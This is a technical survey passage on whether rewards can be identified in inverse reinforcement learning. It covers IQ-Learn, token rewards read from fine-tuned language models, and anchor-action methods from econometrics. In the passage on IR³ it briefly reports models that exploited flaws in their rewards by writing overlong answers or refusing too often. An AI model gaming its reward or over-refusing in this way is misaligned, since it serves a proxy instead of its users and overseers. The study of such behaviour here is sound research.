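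Kang describes a correction that does not need a model of the dynamics. It fits a second function ζ(s,a) to predict V_Q(s') by least squares, then subtracts γ²(V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a))² from the squared error. With the best ζ, this removes exactly the variance term. In IQ-Learn, the correction would restore r₀, the smallest reward that fits the expert, and not the expert's true reward. Belomestny and colleagues also estimate r₀ when the dynamics are unknown, but they fit the policy first and then approximate the transition operator with a finite set of basis functions. They bound the error from each stage.

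### Benchmarks and reward correlations

IQ-Learn became popular because it imitated well from very little data. The table gives the returns that Garg and colleagues reported in 2021 for simulated robots trained on one demonstration.

| Task | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
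| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

These scores measure the policy, while the paper's main evidence about the reward is a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on Hopper. According to the appendix, this correlation is between total rewards over whole episodes, after training on 10 demonstrations. The appendix does not specify which policy produced the episodes, so it is unclear whether they covered states outside the expert's usual path. The correlations were 0.99 on CartPole, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong.

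Episode totals of the learned and true rewards can correlate for reasons that have little to do with the reward's form. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, so the total equals the length of the episode, and any positive constant reward would have a correlation of 1. Hopper also gives a bonus for each step it stays upright. GAIL's reward had a correlation of 0.90 on Hopper, although an exact GAIL solution would have a constant reward. The correlation of 0.86 on Half-Cheetah is better evidence, because its episodes have a fixed length.

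Even a perfect correlation between total recovered reward and total true reward would not identify the reward. With deterministic dynamics, a fixed starting state and endless episodes, potential shaping changes every path's discounted total by the same constant. Every reward that fits the expert, including the logarithm of the expert's policy, therefore has totals that correlate perfectly with the true ones. In the two-state example, totals under r₀ have a correlation of 1 with the true totals, but the rewards at individual steps in the expert's data have a correlation of only 0.45.

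Even a high correlation at each step would not show that the recovered reward transfers to a changed environment. For example, before the swap, taking action 2 and arriving in state 2 always occur together, so a reward for one has a correlation of 1 with a reward for the other across the expert's transitions. After the swap, the correlation is −1. Data from the original environment cannot show which of the two is rewarded, and they provide even less information about states the expert never visited.

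Garg and colleagues also show pictures of rewards learned from 30 demonstrations in a small grid world. In a separate grid, IQ-Learn's rewards looked very similar to those from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and IQ-Learn ran more than three times as fast. Agreement between two algorithms in one environment is weak evidence about the true reward, because both may select similar members of the same family of rewards.

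Another test used a robot arm whose target moved in every episode. With 50 demonstrations and practice, IQ-Learn scored 926, against about 990 for the expert and 440 for GAIL. This is evidence that IQ-Learn imitates well across goals. It isn't evidence that the learned reward would still work under new dynamics, because the arm's dynamics stayed the same and the learner practised on the moving targets.

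### The state-only variant in practice

The state-only variant uses the learner's actions in place of the expert's, so it needs the next state that the learner's action would produce. The recorded data contain only the state that followed the expert's action. Unless the two actions have the same effect, the learner needs a model of the dynamics or a simulator that it can start from any state.

Garg and colleagues' variant scored 2,507 on Hopper with one demonstration and 3,465 with 10, which was close to the expert's score. They also plotted the variant's reward in a maze. The reward was high on all sides of the target and did not depend on the direction of movement. Al-Hafez and colleagues later found that the variant performed poorly on standard benchmarks.

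Their alternative trains an inverse dynamics model on the learner's own experience to predict the action from two successive states, then uses the model to fill in the expert's missing actions. Returns were close to those achieved with recorded actions. But the resulting Q-function implies a reward that can depend on the action, so the method drops the restriction that let the state-only variant identify a reward.

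### LS-IQ

Garg and colleagues' exact analysis averages the squared penalty over the expert's data, but for continuous control their program also averages it over the learner's data, which makes training more stable. Al-Hafez and colleagues analysed this change and built LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning) on it. With equal weights, the penalty is

ψ(r) = (c/2) ( E_ρ_E[r²] + E_ρ[r²] ),

where ρ is the learner's occupancy and c sets the strength. Maximising ρ_E r − ρ r − (c/2)(ρ_E + ρ)r² at each state-action pair gives

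r*(s,a) = (1/c) (ρ_E − ρ)/(ρ_E + ρ).

This reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c. The corresponding divergence is the χ²-divergence between the expert's occupancy and an equal mixture of the expert's and learner's occupancies. This divergence cannot exceed 1, whereas IQ-Learn's original χ²-divergence has no upper limit. The fraction in r* equals 2D* − 1, where D* is GAIL's optimal discriminator. When the learner's occupancy matches the expert's exactly, D* is 1/2 everywhere, so the reward is zero everywhere.

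Completing the square turns the objective into a regression. Apart from the entropy term, this regression fits the implied reward to targets of 1/c on the expert's transitions and −1/c on the learner's. The targets depend only on who produced the data, so they don't show whether the expert valued the state, the action or what followed.

Under this penalty, the softmax of Q is no longer the learner's best response, so Al-Hafez and colleagues add a second critic that accounts for the squared rewards on the learner's future path. This correction made little difference in their experiments.

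A larger improvement came from giving Q a fixed target of 1/(c(1−γ)) on the expert's data, which is the discounted value of receiving a reward of 1/c forever. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the objective and justify it only by intuition and results. The fixed target also removes information about the reward. If the learner matches the expert exactly, the expert's and learner's targets have equal weight at every state-action pair, and the Q-function that balances them is the same constant everywhere.

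LS-IQ also changes how the algorithm treats absorbing states, where an episode ends. IQ-Learn gives them a value of zero, which can make ending an episode attractive. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a learner that receives −1 forever has a value of −100, while one that receives −1 and then stops has a value of −1. LS-IQ continues the fixed reward after the end, so a learner's step into an absorbing state also has a value of −100. In a toy task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, the agent reached its goal consistently with this correction but not with IQ-Learn's treatment. LS-IQ still sets the reward after the end by convention rather than inferring it from the expert.

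Al-Hafez and colleagues compared LS-IQ with four other methods on six simulated robots, using between 1 and 25 demonstrations. LS-IQ matched or beat the other methods, and its advantage was clearest when the expert's actions were missing. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID*, found absorbing states still hard to handle in vision-based drone flight and designed their own treatment. Their drone flew through real forests at an average of 7 metres per second. They had trained the policy only in simulation and did not retrain it for the real flights, so these flights did not test the learned reward.

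### Coherent soft imitation

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, reverse the usual order. They first clone the expert's policy by supervised learning, then define a fixed reward from the clone π̂:

r̃(s,a) = λ [ log π̂(a|s) − log p(a|s) ],

where p is a prior policy that chooses uniformly. They call the reward coherent because the clone is soft-optimal for it. With |A| actions, it is the logarithm of the policy plus the constant log|A|, multiplied by λ. Reinforcement learning then refines the clone with further experience.

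If refinement uses the same entropy weight λ and solves the problem exactly, it returns the clone unchanged under any dynamics, for the same reason as with AIRL's unrestricted score. A lower λ can improve on the clone. If the expert is soft-optimal and the clone is exact, r̃ is a shaped version of the true reward, so policies rank the same under both rewards in the original environment. In the two-state example, refinement without an entropy bonus raises the return starting in state 1 from 0.62 to 1. The ranking does not carry over to new dynamics, and after the swap r̃ fails in the same way as AIRL's unrestricted score.

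For finite data, Watson and colleagues design the cloned policy to revert to the prior in unfamiliar states. The reward is then about zero in those states. In demonstrated states, it is positive for demonstrated actions and negative for others. This encourages the agent to return to familiar states, which helps imitation, but the zeros come from the prior, not the expert's preferences.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tune large robot policies trained on demonstrations. It justifies the reward with the same shaping theorem, so the reward is no better identified at this larger scale.

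### A guarantee for inverse Q-learning

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, prove that a similar method can match an expert's return from a fixed dataset, without assuming that the expert's policy belongs to a known class. They assume instead that the learner has a class of functions containing Q^π for every policy π, where Q^π(s,a) is the value, with no entropy bonus, of taking action a in state s and then following π. They call problems that meet this assumption Q^π-realisable.

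Their algorithm, SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), uses the objective

L(π,Q) = E_ρ_E[ Q(s,a) − Σ_a' π(a'|s) Q(s,a') ].

When Q is the learner's Q^π under the true reward, L equals (1−γ) times the difference between the expert's return and the learner's. The learner does not know this Q^π, but the class contains it, so a policy that makes L small for every Q in the class must have a return close to the expert's. SPOIL alternates between finding the Q that makes L largest and shifting the policy towards actions with high Q. Moulin and colleagues point out that IQ-Learn's objective reduces to L when its entropy term and penalty are removed.

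If Q^π is always a weighted sum of d known features, SPOIL comes within ε of the expert's normalised return using a number of samples proportional to d/((1−γ)⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For general function classes, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴. Neither result requires the expert to be soft-optimal.

The guarantee covers the return but not the reward. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves L unchanged, because that function appears in both terms. When π equals the expert's policy, L is zero for every Q, so any critic in the class satisfies the objective.

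## Rewards read from language models trained on demonstrations

Developers often teach a language model to follow instructions by collecting prompts with good answers and training the model to make those answers more probable. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that it is also inverse reinforcement learning, so that a fine-tuned model contains a reward for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes.

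### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Writing can be treated as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, so the dynamics are deterministic. An end-of-text token finishes the episode, and the value after it is zero. Since every text is finite, the discount γ can be 1, as it is in Li and colleagues' work. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logits can therefore serve as Q.

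Without its penalty, IQ-Learn's objective reduces to the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. The same cancellation of soft values works for a text of H tokens at γ = 1, because the value at the end is zero. What remains is an average over the demonstrations,

J*(Q) = E[ Σ_t log π_Q(a_t|s_t) ].

Supervised fine-tuning maximises exactly this. The equivalence holds only for the version of IQ-Learn that does not select a reward.

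Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy's occupancy. Their proof requires a strongly convex penalty, which the equivalence rules out. The proof also assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the saddle point, where a squared penalty would make the reward zero everywhere.

### Whole answers and single tokens

At γ = 1, potential shaping adds v(s_t) − v(s_(t+1)) to the reward for token t. Over a finished answer these terms sum to v(prompt), because the final value is zero. Every answer to the same prompt gains the same amount, so shaping cannot change how the answers rank. If the writer is soft-optimal at λ = 1, the total reward of an answer is

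Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = log π(answer|prompt) + V(prompt).

The writer's probabilities therefore determine the difference in reward between two complete answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts, because V(prompt) is unknown.

They also do not determine how an answer's total reward is divided among its tokens. Suppose the totals under two token rewards differ by the same constant c for every answer to a prompt. Let v of a partial text be c minus the sum of the differences between the two rewards so far. Then v is zero at the end of every answer, and the two rewards differ by exactly the shaping that v produces. So every way of dividing the totals among the tokens fits the writer equally well.

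Suppose every answer has two tokens, each either "a" or "b", and the writer gets a reward of 1 for completing "ab" and 0 otherwise. The soft value is log(1 + e) = 1.31 after "a" and log 2 = 0.69 after "b", so the writer starts with "a" 65% of the time. After "a", it chooses "b" 73% of the time. After "b", it is equally likely to choose either token. All four rewards in the table produce this behaviour.

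| Reward | First token a | First token b | a, then a | a, then b | b, then either | Probability of a if answers stop after one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Log of the policy | −0.43 | −1.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.69 | 0.65 |
| IQ-Learn with a weak squared penalty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.59 |
| Credit moved to the first token | 5 | 0 | −5 | −4 | 0 | 0.99 |

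The rows of the table still give the same prediction after some changes. If a filter forbids b after a, three answers remain, and in each row they have the same total reward. Every row therefore correctly predicts that only a third of the writer's answers will start with a. But if a length limit cuts answers to one token, the prediction depends on how the reward is split between tokens, so the rows give different predictions.

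AIRL's remedy, a reward that depends only on the state, fails here. It works only if states are linked through shared predecessors, and a text's only predecessor is the same text without its last token. So "a" is linked to "b", and "aa" to "ab", but "a" is not linked to "aa". Adding 5 to the reward for "a" and subtracting 5 from the rewards for "aa" and "ab" changes none of the writer's choices. The last row of the table differs from the true reward in this way. Restricting the reward to states doesn't rule out any rewards, because each text ends with the token that produced it.

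There is an exception when the writer can stop after any token and we know that finished texts carry no reward of their own. The log-odds of a token against stopping then equal the soft value of the longer text, and these values determine the reward of every partial answer. With language models, though, people usually want to reward the finished answer.

### Training on the recovered reward

Li and colleagues use their token rewards to train the fine-tuned model further. The natural choice of reward is log π_SFT(a|s), where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model. Like the reward in coherent soft imitation, it is a shaped version of the demonstrator's reward if the demonstrator is soft-optimal. Without an entropy bonus, an agent trained on it would learn to give the most probable answer, which tends to be short because each extra token adds a negative number to the total reward.

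To counter this, they subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

This corrects for length, but the shaping argument no longer applies, because the difference is a shaped version of the demonstrator's reward minus a reward that would explain the half-trained model. Summed over an answer, the difference is the log-odds of an ideal classifier that tells the two models' texts apart. Like the signal from a GAIL discriminator, it disappears if the two models match, and Li and colleagues observe that it shrinks when they take the checkpoint too late.

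Their algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, makes each token more or less likely according to the sum of r̂ from that token onwards. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then applied the algorithm using the same prompts. On three sets of instructions, GPT-4o chose the resulting models' answers over those of the fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, rose by 0.2 to 0.5.

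The variants tested in the paper are informative about the reward. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned model on Arena-Hard, which the paper describes as the set that best separates models.

| Reward used in training | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r̂, token by token | 62.5 | 55.2 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| Sum of r̂, all on the last token | 60.3 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 58.0 |
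| log π_SFT | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| log π_SFT with the soft values added back | 59.3 | 52.9 | 51.8 | 56.0 |

Training with log π_SFT, the reward that the theory supports, made the models worse. They lost to the fine-tuned model in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three sets of instructions.

Moving all of r̂ to the last token leaves every answer's total unchanged, so exact optimisation would produce the same policy either way, but Mistral's win rate fell by 11 points. As the variant is defined, adding the soft values back to log π_SFT should also make no difference, because they sum to a constant for each prompt. Li and colleagues prove that the expected gradients are equal. Yet the win rates differ by 8 to 13 points, so either the optimiser is responsible or the program did not set the final value to zero. In both comparisons, the win rates reflect how easily an algorithm can learn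 from a reward, and we cannot infer from them which division of credit matches the demonstrator's.

Li and colleagues guarantee that a gain under r̂ carries over to the true reward if it exceeds 2H times the largest error in r̂ at any token, where H is the maximum answer length in tokens. Their answers could run to 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee would cover a gain of 1 only if r̂ were accurate to about 0.0005 at every token. No experiment compares r̂ with a known reward.

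### Logits, preferences and the penalty

The idea of reading logits as Q-values comes from earlier work on preference data. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) study direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. They prove that rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one on text, and conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true even of an untrained model, so it is not evidence that training instilled a particular goal. They also point out that the logits have a free parameter in each state, which acts as a potential.

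Their token reward is λ log π(a|s) − λ log π_ref(a|s), which looks like r̂. The reference model is better justified here than the checkpoint in r̂, because the training objective penalises KL divergence from the reference model with weight λ. The log-ratio is therefore a shaped version of the reward that the model was trained to maximise. The checkpoint would be equally justified only if the demonstrator had been trying to stay close to that half-trained model.

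Preferences between whole answers again determine only total rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all shaped versions of a reward imply the same preferences when both answers start from the same prompt. They also altered the salary and job level in a summary of a Reddit post, and the altered tokens received low rewards, which they take as evidence that the model can still assign credit to tokens. Li and colleagues found that a wrong multiplier in a calculation of overtime pay also received a low reward. But a model that predicts text well will give such tokens low probability whatever its reward. The log-ratio is also an advantage, so it includes the value of what follows as well as the token's own reward. In the two-token example, the log of the policy favours a as the first token, although a earns nothing by itself.

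Rafailov and colleagues also searched for high-probability summaries by keeping the five best partial texts at each step. This raised the win rate by 10–15%, but wider searches produced very long summaries and lower win rates. The improvement is evidence that the model's probabilities are useful, within limits, for ranking texts. This evidence does not depend on any particular division of credit.

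Wulfmeier and colleagues keep IQ-Learn's squared penalty, so their method selects a reward. Each token leads to only one next state, so the penalty has none of the bias that random transitions cause. But it still selects the smallest reward that fits, and in the two-token example that reward gives the wrong prediction for one-token answers.

The method worked well for imitation. On English-to-German translation, plain likelihood training scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and the penalised versions scored between 33.7 and 35.7. Answers in other tasks also became more varied. Training the model on text it had generated added little accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the same tree structure that makes AIRL fail, since a model that can only append tokens can never return to the text as it was before a mistake.

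They had no true reward to compare with, so they correlated each answer's total learned reward with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths problems, against roughly zero for plain likelihood. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they depend on V(prompt), which behaviour doesn't determine and which is arbitrary under plain likelihood training. Training also included some of the model's own text, which helps the method distinguish the model's writing from the reference answers. The correlations suggest that the learned reward is a usable measure of quality, but the demonstrators' reward could still be quite different.

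### Recovering a known training reward

Three studies provide more direct evidence because the researchers knew the reward they were trying to recover. Each compares a tuned model π_E with the base model π₀ it came from. If tuning maximises a reward R(x,y) for answer y to prompt x, minus λ times the KL divergence from π₀, its exact solution satisfies

R(x,y) = λ log( π_E(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x),

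where Z(x) is a constant for each prompt. Samples from both models therefore determine R/λ for whole answers, up to that constant.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the log-ratio by training a network to pick out the tuned model's answer from among several by the base model. They tested it on models that had learned to exploit flaws in their rewards, for instance by writing long answers or refusing too often. The recovered reward correlated with the true one at 0.89 or higher, which is good evidence that the method recovers the part of the reward that theory says behaviour can reveal. Models trained on the recovered reward also won about half their comparisons with the original tuned models. This is weaker evidence, because training the same base model on the exact log-ratio would reproduce the tuned model by construction. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards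 can explain a policy and say that their method does not need the exact one.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) recovered rewards from two small models tuned to avoid toxic text. The rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy, but they were learned from examples already sorted by toxicity, so the accuracy partly reflects that choice. When the researchers used the recovered reward to retrain the smaller model, it produced toxic text for 6.2% of prompts, compared with 6.7% after the original tuning and 12.4% before it. Among the 60 rewards saved during one run, eight classified about equally well, but the scores they gave toxic and harmless text differed widely from one reward to another. This variety must come from the method, because a single toxicity classifier had supplied the true reward. Joselowitz and colleagues instead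 regard it as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, instead estimate a probability distribution over rewards and update it through five rounds of paired answers. They describe the narrowing of this distribution as a reduction in non-identifiability. In the sense used here, it is mostly a reduction in sampling error, because they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. More pairs improve the estimates of the weights, but no number of pairs would show how the reward is divided among tokens.

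The sampling error still had practical consequences. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Training on a reward leads a model to write texts that neither of the original models was likely to produce, and a reward estimated from too few pairs can be badly wrong on those texts.

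## Methods that take some rewards as known

The behaviour of one expert in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined. An observer who already knows the reward of one action in each state can work out those numbers and the rewards of all the other actions. Econometricians call the action with the known reward a reference or normalising action, and machine-learning researchers call it an anchor action. The approach works even when rewards depend on the action and the dynamics are random. Its weakness is that the known rewards must come from a source other than the expert's behaviour.

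### The anchor-action theorem

For each state s, let a_s be the anchor action, which may differ between states, and let g(s) be its known reward. Suppose also that the observer knows π, P and γ, and that the expert takes the anchor action with positive probability in every state. Kang credits the resulting theorem to Magnac and Thesmar and proves it in three steps.

The first step uses the ratios of the expert's choice probabilities, which give every Q-value in a state relative to the anchor's:

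Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_s) = log π(a|s) − log π(a_s|s).

The second step finds the soft value V. By the softmax rule, Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + log π(a_s|s). By the soft Bellman equation, Q(s,a_s) is also g(s) plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two equal gives

V(s) = g(s) − log π(a_s|s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a_s) V(s').

The only unknown in this equation is V, the value of always taking the anchor action and collecting g(s) − log π(a_s|s) at each step. The equation is linear, and because γ is below 1, it has exactly one bounded solution.

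The third step recovers the rewards. V gives the anchor's Q-value, the first step then gives all the others, and

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

Rawat and Rust call this case exactly identified because the |S| known rewards fix the |S| numbers that behaviour leaves undetermined. Any choice of g is therefore consistent with any policy, so no amount of data on the expert's behaviour can show that g is wrong. Additional knowledge can reveal an error because it gives more equations than unknowns, and Magnac and Thesmar point out that researchers can test the extra restrictions.

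### Replacing a bus engine

The standard case is Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, and replacement is the natural anchor action.

Replacement leads to a fresh engine whatever the old mileage was, so the last term in the equation for V is the same number in every state. If replacement also costs the same at every mileage, V(s) equals a constant minus the logarithm of the replacement probability. Suppose Zurcher replaced 1% of engines at one mileage and 10% at a higher one. A bus at the lower mileage would be worth log 10, or about 2.3, more than a bus at the higher mileage. The third step turns such differences into a monthly running cost at each mileage.

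Kang describes the cost of a new engine as part of the model's specification, but Rust estimated it after setting the running cost of a fresh engine to zero. Either convention fixes only a constant, since an equal error in every g(s) shifts all rewards equally and leaves behaviour unchanged. The assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage does affect the result. If the company could sell old engines, and the low-mileage one fetched 1 more than the high-mileage one, the difference in value between the two buses would be 3.3 instead of 2.3.

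### A correct anchor and a wrong one

In the two-state example, take action 1 as the anchor. Its true reward is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and the expert's log probability for it is −0.974 in both. Action 1 always leads to state 1, so the second step gives

V(1) = 0 + 0.974 + 0.5 V(1) = 1.948

V(2) = 1 + 0.974 + 0.5 V(1) = 2.948.

These are the true soft values. For action 2, the third step gives −0.474 + 1.948 − 1.474 = 0 in state 1 and −0.474 + 2.948 − 1.474 = 1 in state 2, so the observer recovers the whole reward.

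If the observer has no information about action 1 and follows the common practice of setting its reward to zero in both states, V is 1.948 in both. The reward for action 2 is then −0.474 + 1.948 − 0.974 = 0.5 in both states. This is the taste for action 2 again, which fits the original behaviour exactly but predicts the wrong action after the swap.

The inferred preference between the states comes entirely from the anchor. Every reward that fits this expert is δ higher for action 1 in state 2 than in state 1, so an observer who fixes g(2) − g(1) has chosen δ. The prediction after the swap favours the wrong action whenever the assumed difference is below 0.5. If the observer also knew that action 2 has reward 0 in state 1, the mistake would show, because the zero anchor would contradict the expert's choices.

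### Normalisation or assumption

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it fixes the location of the reward without limiting the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict it after a change. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also warns that the anchor can affect predictions and other estimates. It explains that economists set the reference payoff to zero because they rarely have data on payoffs or values.

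Kang is right about fit, and Rawat and Rust are right about prediction. The anchor fixes a separate number for each state, not the single constant that the word "location" suggests. In a one-off choice, those numbers wouldn't matter, because only differences between the available actions affect the decision. But in a sequence of choices, the anchor's reward in one state affects how attractive it is to reach that state from another.

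An error e(s) in the anchor's reward produces an error w(s) in the soft value, where w(s) = e(s) + γE[w(s')|s,a_s]. The inferred rewards are wrong by w(s) − γE[w(s')|s,a], which is potential shaping. Every function w arises from some e, so the possible choices of the anchor's reward correspond one to one with the behaviour-equivalent rewards.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) turns this into a general rule. If a prediction varies among models that fit the data equally well, the data cannot determine it for all true parameter values. Otherwise, every normalisation gives the same prediction.

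### Predictions that survive a wrong anchor

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) derive conditions for identifying behaviour after almost any change to the environment or the rewards. They express every action's rewards in terms of the anchor action's, then check whether the predicted behaviour after the change still depends on the anchor action's rewards.

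Adding a known amount to some rewards is safe because two rewards that differ by potential shaping still differ by the same shaping afterwards, and so still imply the same policy. Removing an action is safe for the same reason, since it is equivalent to adding an enormous penalty to that action, although further conditions apply if some states disappear too. Changing the dynamics is generally unsafe. Most proportional changes to rewards are also unsafe, as is giving one group of people the preferences of another.

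The table compares the predictions of the correct and the wrong anchor in the two-state example.

| Change | Probability of action 2, correct anchor | Probability of action 2, wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Add 1 to the reward for action 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Double all rewards in state 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 in state 1, 0.76 in state 2 |
| Swap the actions' destinations | 0.38 | 0.62 |

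Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that predicting behaviour correctly is necessary but not sufficient for predicting welfare. Adding 1 to the reward for action 1 raises the soft value of state 2 by 1 under either anchor, but this is a 34% gain with the correct anchor and a 51% gain with the wrong one. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* likewise shows that welfare levels and percentage changes in welfare generally depend on the normalisation, while market shares do not.

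Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences with a model of firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers typically assume a value of zero for the fixed cost of operating, the cost of entry, or the scrap value that a firm recovers when it leaves. If they set fixed costs to zero, operating looks very profitable, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values must be high to explain why firms do not all enter and stay. A subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs then appears larger than it is, and the model overpredicts how often firms would enter and leave. If they set scrap values to zero, estimated entry costs come out low or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

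The second case from Kalouptsidi and colleagues uses real data on American farmland, where field owners decide whether to plant crops. In an earlier study, Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added land resale prices, which they treated as a measure of the owners' value function, and rejected Scott's zeros using the combined data. The models with and without those zeros predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but different responses to a rise in replanting costs that resembled a fertiliser tax, in some cases with opposite signs.

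Some predictions can be identified if the reward's parametric form is correct. Economists often ask how behaviour would change if market conditions became more volatile, which is a change in dynamics. The data do not determine the answer without restrictions on the reward, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that they do in most published examples, given the functional forms the studies assume. In games with competing players, however, even the effect of adding a known amount to one player's payoffs is undetermined, according to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), because the addition alters that player's behaviour, which affects rivals much as a change in dynamics would.

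An observer who knows the anchor only roughly can report a range of answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues take this approach in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* because the data determine exact answers for only a narrow set of changes. In the two-state example, if g(2) − g(1) is known to lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the probability of action 1 after the swap must be between 0.57 and 0.67.

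### GLADIUS: a likelihood and an anchored Bellman error

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy and the dynamics exactly. Rust's original algorithm works with estimates, but it solves the soft Bellman equation again for every trial reward, and each step of the solution takes on the order of |S|³ operations. Kang and co-authors' *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (2025) introduces GLADIUS, which is designed for problems with too many states for Rust's algorithm. GLADIUS needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a separate estimate of the policy.

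GLADIUS trains a Q-function to minimise the sum of two losses. One is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which determines Q up to a function of the state. The other is the squared Bellman error at the anchor action, which determines that function:

[ Q(s,a_s) − g(s) − γE[V_Q(s')|s,a_s] ]².

A second network, ζ(s,a), learns to predict V_Q(s'), which corrects the one-sample bias as it would in IQ-Learn. The program also uses ζ as the expected future value when it calculates the reward, Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). Training alternates between the two networks.

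If g is zero, the second loss is IQ-Learn's squared penalty applied to the anchor action alone. IQ-Learn's penalty distorts the policy at any finite strength. Because the second loss covers only the anchor action, for any policy some function of the state brings the anchored error to zero. The two losses in GLADIUS therefore do not conflict, and the exact solution gives the expert's policy whatever their relative weights.

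Rawat and Rust report that, if the networks can represent the true functions, the error of GLADIUS after T training steps on N samples is of order 1/T + 1/N. They describe this as the first such global guarantee for methods that minimise squared Bellman errors. The guarantee applies to the reward that corresponds to the chosen g, so with g set to zero in the two-state example, GLADIUS would converge reliably to the taste for action 2.

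### DeepPQR and GenPQR: classification, then regression

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020), named for policy, Q and reward, performs the steps of the theorem separately. It first estimates the expert's policy, for instance with AIRL, and discards AIRL's own reward. It then estimates the anchor action's Q-function by repeated regression, and finally the reward. The regression for the anchor can use only the transitions in which the expert took that action, and there may be few of these.

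GenPQR, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, uses every transition and allows a wider range of known quantities. The observer specifies an average reward in each state,

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the weights μ(a|s) sum to one. Putting all the weight on one action gives an ordinary anchor. The proof is the same as before, with the policy μ in place of the anchor action. An off-the-shelf classifier estimates log π, and regressions then find the Q-function of μ for the reward log π − g:

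Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')], with a' drawn from μ.

The reward is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_a' μ(a'|s) Q(s,a') + g(s). An observer who doubts one normalisation can try another by reusing the estimated policy and repeating only the regressions, so checking how much a prediction depends on the choice takes little computation.

The GenPQR experiments used a simulated task in which the anchor's reward really was zero. Both methods started from the same AIRL estimate of the policy, and the figures are averages over 100 runs.

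| Trajectories | Transitions with the anchor action | DeepPQR, mean squared error | GenPQR, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest where the expert rarely took the anchor action. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. A rare anchor also loosens GenPQR's error bound, which grows with the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s) and contains a factor of 1/(1−γ).

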